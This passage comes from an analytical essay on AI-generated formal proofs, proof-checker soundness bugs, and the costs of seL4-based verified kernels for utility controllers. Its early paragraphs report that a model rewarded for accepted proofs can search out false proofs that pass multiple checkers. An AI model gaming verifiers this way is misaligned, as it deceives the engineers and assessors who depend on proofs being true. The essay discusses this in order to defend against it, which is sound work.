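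Neither de Moura's account of the Collatz fault nor the August release notes name an accepted theorem that depended on any of these faults. De Moura adds that the Collatz fault and the mistakes Selsam had found by 1 August could be reached only through metaprogramming, so an honest author is unlikely to have triggered one by accident.

An AI agent differs from a human author because a model trained to get proofs accepted is rewarded for any proof the checker accepts, even a false one. This also undermines the usual argument for adding a second checker. If two checkers each accepted one false proof in a million, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one false proof in a trillion would pass both. But a model can search for a false proof that passes both, as Kumar's model did.

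Paulson wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own checker missed. Within a month, nanoda, an independent checker, had rejected several exploits that the official checker accepted. A second checker is evidently worth having, though nanoda also accepted one of the August exploits.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a $256 bet on whether, within a year, a false AI-generated proof will pass Comparator and then survive at least 48 hours of scrutiny by experienced Lean programmers. Both bettors expect AI to find more soundness bugs, but the sceptic, who writes Lean metaprograms professionally, argues that hacks are brittle. For example, Lean immediately rejects the Collatz declaration when someone writes it out as ordinary source text. He worries more about a small exploit inside an enormous proof.

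Some faults mislead the user without affecting the proof checker. In Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), an error in how Lean cuts up strings of text made it display a nonsensical proof with check marks. *Who watches the watchers*, by kirancodes, describes a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the software that all Lean programs, including the official checker, need while they run.

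### Checkers with proofs of their own

In October, Lean's developers made rechecking much easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new command, `lake check`, which exports a finished development and rechecks it in a sandbox. With the `--paranoid` option, it uses the official checker, four others, and a version of the official one that stops if its memory becomes corrupted.

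One of the four, con-leche, is the first checker for Lean written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and its proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. The theorem is that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, a mathematical world in which all of them are true. A contradiction can't be true in any such world, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one, provided the set theory is consistent and the program runs as written.

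The set theory involved is somewhat stronger than the usual foundation of mathematics because it adds infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are extremely large infinite sets. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that this theory and Lean prove exactly the same statements in second-order arithmetic, the part of mathematics concerned with whole numbers and sets of them. Engineers have little reason to fear a contradiction in this theory, since mathematicians have studied such theories for decades without finding one.

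The verification is somewhat circular because Lean's official checker verified con-leche's proof. In principle, a bug in that checker could have let through a false proof of consistency. Other checkers reduce this risk. Lean's *Checker "kiota"*, a page of test results, shows that kiota, another independent checker in Rust, also accepted con-leche. People also had to judge whether the consistency theorem was stated correctly.

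Con-leche could still go wrong if Lean's compiler or runtime has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the Rust version, con-ron, is a refinement of con-leche's checking algorithm. An error in Lean's runtime is very unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so a proof that passes both checkers is well protected against such errors.

All this takes little time. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds on eight threads, and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official checker. This check strengthens the evidence that the summer's faults left no false theorems in Mathlib.

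### Second checkers for Isabelle and Rocq

The main proofs about kernels are not in Lean, however. seL4's are in Isabelle, and the proofs about xv6 and Anthropic's 123 libraries are in Rocq.

Isabelle can record each proof as data for another program to check, and researchers in Munich have verified a checker for such records. Isabelle normally doesn't keep them, because they take up a lot of memory. Nobody appears to have rechecked all of seL4's proofs this way.

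Rocq comes with a separate program, `rocqchk`, that rechecks compiled proof files. It shares much of its code with the main checker, so it is better at catching tampered files than mistakes in that shared code. The MetaRocq project has verified a checker for a large part of Rocq's logic, but some features are still missing.

Neither Isabelle nor Rocq has an equivalent of `lake check --paranoid`. But an agent has already translated the whole xv6 development into Lean, so Lean's checkers can provide a second check on the proof if the translated theorem and machine model mean the same as the originals. AI-assisted bug hunts have received less publicity for Isabelle and Rocq than for Lean, so a shorter list of recent faults wouldn't necessarily mean that the two systems are safer.

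### Proofs of millions of lines

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a pre-AI project about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 person-years and 500,000 lines. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and 13 million lines. A specialist reading 50 lines an hour would need about 148 years of full-time work to finish it.

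Running the checker can itself be difficult. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes its author's attempt to compile the Fermat proof on his own machine, which ran out of memory. The proof compiled after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura says the current method of rechecking with external checkers does not scale to the largest developments, one of which has over 50 million lines. A buyer may therefore be unable to get a second check of the proofs that are too long to read.

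People still have to read the final statement and every definition it depends on, which can be a small fraction of the whole. For an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous result in algebra, the file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines, but Xena Project counts only about 5,600 with relevant definitions. Even so, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

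Skipping this reading is risky even if everyone is honest. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 mathematical results in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed the main theorem was included. In Artificial Wasteland's audit, six checkers accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

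In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes an audit of Claude's work formalising 30 pages of new cryptographic arguments for Dalal's company. The proofs needed little human attention, but the definitions and statements went through dozens of revisions. Claude repeatedly swapped the order of "for every" and "there is", an error that is easy to miss. For example, a buyer wants a single time limit within which a breaker opens for every fault. "For every fault, there is a time limit within which the breaker opens" sounds similar, but it allows a limit of an hour for the worst fault.

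The reviewers found most of the mistakes only after they had a document that showed each English statement next to its Lean version. Dalal recommends building such a document early and writing the definitions by hand. The formalisation took one to two times as long as writing the paper, compared with about ten times for a typical formalisation by hand.

An English explanation of a machine-written proof needs separate review. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't follow the written proof it accompanies. The Lean theorem can still be true, but Lean's acceptance doesn't validate the written argument. A manufacturer's safety documents could have the same problem if they explain a generated proof in words.

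Agents can help check that a formal model matches the real program. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), agents rewrote parts of the standard Python interpreter in Lean, tested each part against the original on tens of thousands of inputs, and only then proved theorems about it. A function counted as finished only after a second agent had reviewed it. The tests are a more independent safeguard than the review, because two agents may share a misunderstanding.

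### A checklist for a buyer's assessor

An assessor who receives only a certificate that the checker accepted the proof can't do most of what follows. The manufacturer also has to hand over the full proof files, the approved specification and the exact program that runs on the device. The assessor needs a computer large enough to rebuild the proof, a specialist who can read the formal language, and a protection engineer who knows what the breaker should do.

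1. Record the exact versions of the proof assistant and its libraries, and look up known faults. The Collatz fault, for example, is part of CVE-2026-72844 in the public vulnerability list, as Lutra Security's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) shows.
2. Rebuild everything from a clean copy in a sandbox, with placeholders forbidden. Don't rely on the manufacturer's logs or on check marks in an editor.
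3. Compare the final theorem and its definitions with an approved copy that the agent had no permission to change.
4. List every axiom, oracle and placeholder behind the theorem, and ask for a written reason for each one that isn't standard.
5. Recheck the exported proof with at least one checker that shares no code with the first. If the proof is too large or no such checker exists, record that as a remaining risk.
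6. Read the theorem's assumptions and definitions next to a plain English version. Ask for a realistic example that satisfies all the assumptions at once.
7. Put a known bug back into a copy of the program, as DeepMind did with Signal's code, and confirm that the proof no longer builds.
8. Compare the program on the device, byte for byte, with the one in the theorem. If the theorem covers only source code, find out what connects that code to the compiled program.

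## Costs and benefits for utilities and industrial control

A manufacturer that builds a substation controller on seL4 pays nothing for the kernel's refinement proof, which took 11 person-years, because seL4 and its proofs are open source. It still pays for suitable hardware, drivers, certification, specialist staff and decades of updates. AI-written proofs can lower those costs only where they involve proof work. On plausible figures, making new proofs ten times cheaper would lower the cost per device by about a fifth if the manufacturer needs a new kernel proof, but would save nothing if it can use seL4 unmodified.

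### Costs that remain when the proofs are free

seL4 needs a processor that supports page tables, and many cheap microcontrollers don't. A controller with a network card also needs an IOMMU to restrict the card's access to memory, unless someone has verified the card's driver. This is one of the few places where a cheaper proof could save money on every unit sold.

Drivers take less work than they appear to. Heiser reports that a second-year student wrote the LionsOS driver for one Ethernet controller, and that it has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. LionsOS can also run an unmodified Linux driver in a virtual machine, but Heiser rules this out for safety-critical devices because the driver then relies on Linux, so the breaker would need a new driver. At a few hundred lines, that driver would also be a reasonable target for an AI agent to prove correct.

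Old control software is harder to deal with. Trustworthy Systems' *Laot*, which describes a project to protect remote power stations and similar plant, notes that the software in utilities' controllers is often too fragile to change and its source code may be missing. Virtual machines help with programs that run on a standard operating system. Bill Nguyen of UNSW Sydney told the 2026 seL4 Summit that LionsOS can now run Windows, which many control rooms use for their operator screens. But his version is for Intel-compatible processors, and seL4's Intel proof doesn't cover the virtual-machine extensions. An operator who wanted Windows on a fully verified kernel would need new proofs, which AI could help produce.

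A protection engineer also needs an upper limit on how long the kernel can delay the breaker program. Researchers once calculated such limits for seL4 on Armv6 processors, which are now mostly obsolete. According to Heiser, Arm then stopped publishing how long its processors take to execute each instruction, so the analysis went out of date. Heiser's group has recently redone it for open-source RISC-V processors (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, 2026, *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*). An AI model that writes proofs cannot supply the timing data Arm withholds, so a manufacturer that uses Arm chips still has to rely on measurements, which can miss the worst case.

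Certification covers the whole device, so a verified kernel is only part of the evidence, and somebody has to pay for the assessor to check any generated proof. In the talk *Scoping assurance activities with seL4*, Gage, an assurance lead at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), lists three obstacles: development is complex, few people have the expertise, and the proofs may not cover the buyer's processor or features. The NCSC paid for a developer kit to ease the first two. Heiser believes that ready-made systems such as Kry10 OS and LionsOS have now removed the usability barrier, though his own group develops LionsOS.

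Updates may be the largest cost over a controller's life. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) warns that industrial systems stay in service so long that their networks often contain obsolete products, which no longer receive security updates. A manufacturer supporting a controller for 20 years would have to keep its drivers, network code and kernel current. Other people repair the kernel's proofs if the manufacturer stays with official versions of seL4, but a manufacturer that maintains its own variant has to repair any proofs its changes break.

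### What ABB, the NCSC and Kry10 have found

The most direct evidence of demand from industrial control is the interest of ABB, which makes protection and control systems for power grids and transport. Scholl (2026), of ABB's research division, reported in September on an evaluation of seL4 for such systems. ABB wants to run protection functions with strict deadlines on the same hardware as less critical services. Many teams wrote its existing software over decades, and it runs on several operating systems. Scholl also presented a way to update the less critical programs without disturbing the certified ones, which would reduce how much ABB has to recertify.

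Putting two computers' work on one machine reduces the hardware needed in each unit, and narrower recertification makes each update less expensive. Both benefits come from isolation that seL4 already provides. New proofs would matter to ABB mainly because its design depends on processor-time budgets, which seL4's Arm proofs don't yet cover. ABB doesn't appear to have published costs or timings from the evaluation, or to have committed to a product.

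The NCSC has worked with seL4 since 2016. According to ADS's *NCSC joins the seL4 Foundation* (2022), many government systems previously needed custom hardware to keep sensitive and less sensitive data apart, and replacing some of that hardware with seL4 saved money. The NCSC has also funded further research through a grant intended to make seL4 usable in more complex systems (UNSW, 2022).

A utility shouldn't expect the same saving. The NCSC compared seL4 with expensive custom hardware it would otherwise have had to buy. Most utilities would compare seL4 with an ordinary controller that has no such separation, or with one built on an unverified commercial microkernel such as QNX.

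The NCSC's approach to assurance transfers more easily. Gage gives the example of a contactless payment terminal, where separate components check the card, the payment limit and the number of payments since the customer last entered a PIN. Because seL4 restricts how components communicate, reviewers know where the critical functions are. They can start at the boundary between critical and other components, identify what crosses it, and check where each value came from. For a low-risk product, they might stop after confirming that there are as few connections as possible. For a substation controller, they could trace the trip limit from the engineer's screen to the protection program and spend little time on the logger. Gage adds that this structure makes software updates easier to review, so it could lower certification and upkeep costs without any new proofs.

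Kry10 is aiming its seL4-based operating system at utilities. In its slides, Kry10 (2024) argues that industrial systems need management without downtime, and that security technology has to be simple enough for municipal operators. Martin Dehnel-Wild, Kry10's chief scientist, describes security as an economic question and says the aim is to make an attack so expensive that attackers go elsewhere. Utilities could sensibly apply that test, but Kry10 is selling a product, and no utility appears to have published what it paid for such a system or what it gained.

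Commercial use so far fits the view that volume matters. Heiser's main civilian example is the car maker NIO, which has used seL4 in production vehicles since 2024 and can spread its development costs over a mass-market product. His other examples are mostly military and space systems, where governments pay for security that a commercial buyer might not pay for.

### Cost per device

A simple model shows how much cheaper proofs could change the price of a controller:

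cost per device = (new proofs + integration + certification + lifetime upkeep) / devices sold + extra cost of each unit

If a new kernel proof takes 11 person-years and a person-year costs $250,000, the proof costs $2.75 million. That comes to $2,750 per device if the manufacturer sells 1,000 devices and $27.50 if it sells 100,000. Making the proof ten times cheaper lowers those figures to $275 and $2.75.

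The other terms need assumptions too. The following figures are illustrative, not estimates for a real product:

- **Integration:** 12 person-years, or $3 million, for drivers, old software and testing.
- **Certification:** $1 million.
- **Lifetime upkeep:** one person-year annually for 20 years, or $5 million. Of this, $2 million is for repairing kernel proofs.
- **Extra cost of each unit:** $20 for a more capable processor.

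| Case | Shared costs | Per device, 1,000 sold | Per device, 100,000 sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kernel proof written by hand | $11.75 million | $11,770 | $137.50 |
| New proof ten times cheaper | $9.275 million | $9,295 | $112.75 |
| New proof and proof repairs ten times cheaper | $7.475 million | $7,495 | $94.75 |
| The same, with integration cost halved | $5.975 million | $5,995 | $79.75 |
| seL4's existing proofs, which others maintain | $7 million | $7,020 | $90 |
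| The same, with integration cost halved | $5.5 million | $5,520 | $75 |

The tenfold reduction in the cost of new proofs saves 21% per device at the lower volume. A threefold reduction, close to the minimum that the xv6 project suggests, would save 16%, and free proofs would save 23%, so reductions beyond threefold would add only 7 percentage points at most. The figure of 11 person-years also makes the savings from AI look larger, because the seL4 team expected a second kernel's specifications and proofs to take only 6.

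Proof repair matters more than this suggests, because a manufacturer pays for it throughout the product's life. Cutting the cost of both new proofs and repairs to a tenth saves 36% at the lower volume. Discounting future costs at 5% would reduce the $5 million of upkeep to a present value of about $3.1 million.

When people write the proofs, a manufacturer that needs its own verified kernel pays $4.75 million more than one that can use seL4 unchanged. If AI cuts both kinds of proof work tenfold, the difference falls to $475,000. Cheaper proofs would therefore most help manufacturers that seL4 doesn't suit, perhaps because they use an unsupported processor or need a feature its proofs don't cover. These manufacturers could have a verified kernel without giving up the hardware they want.

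Sales volume affects the cost per device more than AI proof-writing does. Selling 10,000 devices instead of 1,000 lowers that cost from $11,770 to $1,195, even with proofs written by hand. A small manufacturer would gain more from sharing one platform with nine similar firms than from a perfect proof-writing model.

The extra unit cost can also be negative. If seL4 lets one computer do the work of two, as ABB hopes, and the second computer would have cost $300, the manufacturer saves $280 per device after paying for the better processor. It then recovers the shared costs after about 42,000 devices with handwritten proofs, 26,700 with AI-written ones, and 25,000 with seL4's existing proofs. Beyond those volumes, a manufacturer could adopt a verified kernel to save money and get the security at no extra cost.

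AI might also reduce the other costs by writing drivers, translating old code or preparing certification documents. Halving the integration cost in the table would save $1.5 million, more than half of what a tenfold cut in the cost of new proofs would save. But that saving would come from AI as a general programming tool, so it would also make unverified controllers cheaper to develop.

### A guard for equipment already installed

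A utility doesn't have to replace its controllers to benefit from seL4. The Laot project put a small seL4-based device between a controller and the internet. One of its examples is a power station in the Australian desert, which staff manage from a control room in Darwin. The station's controller reads voltages and currents, sends commands to the equipment and accepts remote instructions. Its designers generally didn't expect hostile network traffic.

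The guard lets valid maintenance commands through and blocks everything else. It checks packet headers first and then the commands. An attacker who takes over the guard's outer Ethernet driver can drop packets, but seL4's isolation keeps the driver from sending an invalid command to the controller. The guard also signs outgoing data so the control room can detect changes to readings and logs.

The Alaska Center for Energy and Power joined the project in October 2021 to test the device, but the results don't appear to be public. Kry10's slides show a similar guard with one component that checks the data's format and another that checks whether values are within an allowed range. A range check could reject an attacker's instruction to raise the substation's trip limit from 1,000 to 100,000 amperes, even if the attacker had a valid password. It wouldn't block a harmful value inside the range.

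Guards also improve the economics because they avoid moving old software, may avoid certifying the controller again, and can use one design to protect several makes of controller that share a protocol. If integration costs $1 million, certification $500,000, 20 years of upkeep $2.5 million, and hardware $400 per guard, the cost per guard is $800 with 10,000 sold. Adding $500,000 of handwritten proofs about the driver and filter would raise that to $850. If those proofs were ten times cheaper, the cost would be $805.

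The proofs are a small part of the price, but a guard is well suited to them because its main theorem is short: no command outside the permitted list reaches the controller. When the Laot project began, its developers considered a verified Ethernet driver infeasible. Their group has since verified one, and AI agents have proved that far larger programs do not crash.

### How likely an attack would have to be

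A verified kernel is worth its cost to the people who would otherwise bear the losses if

yearly chance of a damaging attack × loss × share of attacks that isolation would stop × years in service > cost per device

If an attack causes $1 million of damage, the controller lasts 20 years, and isolation would stop every such attack, the device that costs an extra $11,770 pays for itself when the yearly chance of an attack is above about 1 in 1,700. For the high-volume device, which costs an extra $137.50, the threshold is about 1 in 145,000.

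But a verified kernel doesn't stop an attacker who has a valid password, and Western security agencies have warned that pro-Russian hacktivists get into small water, energy, dam and food systems through remote-access software and default passwords. If the kernel's isolation would stop only one damaging attack in 20, the thresholds become about 1 in 85 and 1 in 7,300. Making new proofs and proof repairs ten times cheaper moves the first threshold only to 1 in 133. A small utility might reasonably doubt that any one of its controllers faces a risk that high.

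Verified kernels in pipeline controllers would not have prevented the best-known attack on an American energy company. In 2021, hackers attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the US East Coast. They had used a password to log in to an old remote-access account without multi-factor authentication. The company paid them $4.4 million, according to its chief executive, Joseph Blount, and the total cost was higher because it also shut its pipeline for several days.

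Average losses understate the danger of simultaneous failures. Every unit of a controller model has the same software flaws, so an attacker who finds one can exploit it at many substations at once. A grid operator that could cope with one failed substation might not cope with fifty, so it could reasonably pay more to avoid that outcome than the average loss would justify.

AI is also making software flaws easier to find. Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation told the seL4 Summit that AI analysis of code had gone from producing low-quality reports in early 2025 to finding critical vulnerabilities by early 2026. Claude has also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* adds that a Chinese state-sponsored group probably used Claude Code to run an espionage campaign. None of this evidence concerns substation controllers,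 and defenders can use the same tools to fix bugs first. But utilities are badly placed to benefit from those fixes, because they install updates slowly and some of their equipment no longer gets any.

In the model, doubling the rate of attacks that isolation would stop doubles the value of a verified kernel, while a tenfold fall in the cost of new proofs lowers the kernel's price by about a fifth. AI may therefore strengthen the case for verified kernels more by making such attacks more frequent than by reducing the cost of proofs.

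### Other ways to spend the money

A utility or manufacturer with a fixed budget has to compare verified kernels with other defences, which stop different attacks:

| Defence | Attacker with a valid password | Memory bug in network code | Wrong protection logic | Can protect an old controller unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking equipment off the internet and strengthening logins | Stops many | Makes it harder to reach | No effect | Yes |
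| seL4-based guard | Stops forbidden commands | Blocks much of the malformed traffic | No effect | Yes |
| Network code in a memory-safe language | No effect | Prevents most | No effect | No |
| No-crash proofs about existing libraries | No effect | Prevents those the theorem covers | No effect | No |
| Verified kernel | No effect | Limits the damage | No effect | No |
| Proof of the protection program | No effect | No effect elsewhere | Prevents it if the specification is right | No |

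Most small utilities should start with the first row. Removing a controller's direct internet connection and replacing its default password takes days, works with equipment of any age, and stops the method that hacktivists are known to use. A verified kernel stops different attacks, so it would be just as useful after these fixes, and more useful if attackers who could no longer guess passwords turned to software flaws.

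Memory-safe languages such as Rust are the closest alternative to proof. They prevent buffer overflows and similar errors through compiler rules and runtime checks, so programmers don't need to write specifications. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory errors. That figure comes from large products such as Windows and Chrome, and the share in industrial firmware may differ. A manufacturer could rewrite only the code that decodes network messages, which attackers can reach most easily. AI also makes such rewrites cheaper, so the falling cost of proof doesn't necessarily make it more attractive by comparison.

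Proofs about existing libraries could reach more devices than a new kernel would. According to the same essay, a full proof of a 100,000-line codebase would take 200 person-years even if AI made people ten times faster, assuming that effort grows with the square of code size. Anthropic and Theorem have since covered 123 libraries by proving much less about each, mostly that it won't crash. A manufacturer gets the resulting bug fixes through an ordinary library update, without changing its kernel.

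Unlike these alternatives, a verified kernel protects the breaker program from faults in code that nobody has rewritten, proved or examined. This is valuable in controllers like those ABB describes, which combine critical functions with a lot of old software. A small device that runs one program and accepts no remote connections has little for the kernel to isolate, so its manufacturer would do better to spend the money on the program itself.

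### Who pays for proofs, and who pays for attacks

Much of the money for seL4's recent proofs has come from governments. Heiser lists support from the NCSC and the US research agency DARPA, and says Germany's Cyberagentur is funding proofs of LionsOS and of a multicore version of seL4. When AI makes this work cheaper, those agencies save money first. Utilities benefit if the agencies use the savings to extend the proofs to more processors and features.

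Companies have less reason to pay, because if one manufacturer funds a proof of an open-source kernel, its competitors can use the result for free. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* predicts that this free-rider problem will remain even when AI lowers the cost. Few firms would pay $2.75 million for a proof that also helps their rivals, but some might pay $275,000 because they need the proof themselves, just as companies already fund other open-source software.

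The losses from an attack also fall on people who have no say in the purchase. Suppose a substation attack causes $1 million of damage, with $100,000 falling on the utility and $900,000 on homes and businesses without power. A utility that counts only its own losses will pay at most a tenth of what protection is worth to society. If isolation stops one attack in 20, the utility gains from the $11,770 device only when the yearly chance of an attack exceeds about 1 in 8.5. Regulation could close the gap between the device's value to the utility and its value to society, but no realistic improvement in proof writing would.

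The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act moves some of the responsibility to manufacturers by setting security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. It applies in full from December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of global turnover, according to BriefGlance's *The €15 Million Question* (2026). A manufacturer fined for breaching the act doesn't automatically have to compensate everyone who loses power.

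Manufacturers can show compliance by following a harmonised standard, which gives their product a legal presumption of conformity. The standard for operating systems originally didn't mention formal verification. June Andronick, who leads Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, told the 2026 Summit that this would have penalised verified products, because their makers would have had to produce weaker evidence as well as the proof, such as scans for memory errors that the proof had already ruled out. Andronick proposed entries for proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality, and the drafters accepted all three.

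ETSI's *Essential cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026), an April interim draft from a European standards body, shows what the first of these could involve. The manufacturer must prove that all security-relevant parts of the product meet a formal specification. It must also list the proof's assumptions in enough detail for someone to check them on the real device, as seL4's developers already do. An assessor must fail the product if the specification isn't a complete abstract description of it.

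seL4's own proofs might not be enough to meet that requirement. A later draft, ETSI's *prEN 304 626 V1.0.1*, counts device drivers, authentication services and update mechanisms among an operating system's security-relevant components. If the final standard combines that list with the April wording, the maker of an operating system built on seL4 would have to prove those components too. Cheaper proofs would then have a direct commercial value, because people have proved few of them so far.

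The incentive for utilities' suppliers is still weak, for several reasons:

- The standard is voluntary, and the April draft lists formal verification beside cheaper measures such as code scanning and tests that execute 95% of a program's statements. Which measures a product needs depends on its security profile.
- The April draft describes 16 typical uses of an operating system. The only one labelled as operational technology, the industry's term for computers that control physical equipment, is a remote door-locking system on a trusted network.
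- A protection controller isn't itself an operating system, so its manufacturer could use the standard for only part of the evidence. Hypervisors, which run virtual machines, come under a separate standard, and that may affect products that use seL4 to contain old software.
- The text isn't final. On 11 November 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *What the 17 draft CRA product standards require* (2026), the drafts were awaiting a formal vote and no standard under the act yet gave a presumption of conformity.

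The act could also raise the value of isolation indirectly. Scholl cites the act as a reason that ABB needs timely updates throughout a controller's long life. If isolation lets a manufacturer update the network code every month without recertifying the protection program, the manufacturer saves money on each update, whether or not a regulator gives it credit for the kernel's proof.

A panel at the seL4 Summit discussed why authorities have been slow to require formal verification. Companies won't invest in better tools and training without a market, the market won't grow unless authorities require verification, and authorities won't require it until the tools are mature and enough people are qualified. AI could ease the first of these constraints by letting suppliers produce verified components with less investment. Authorities would still need assessors who can judge a specification and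 a machine-written proof, and training them will take longer than generating the proofs.
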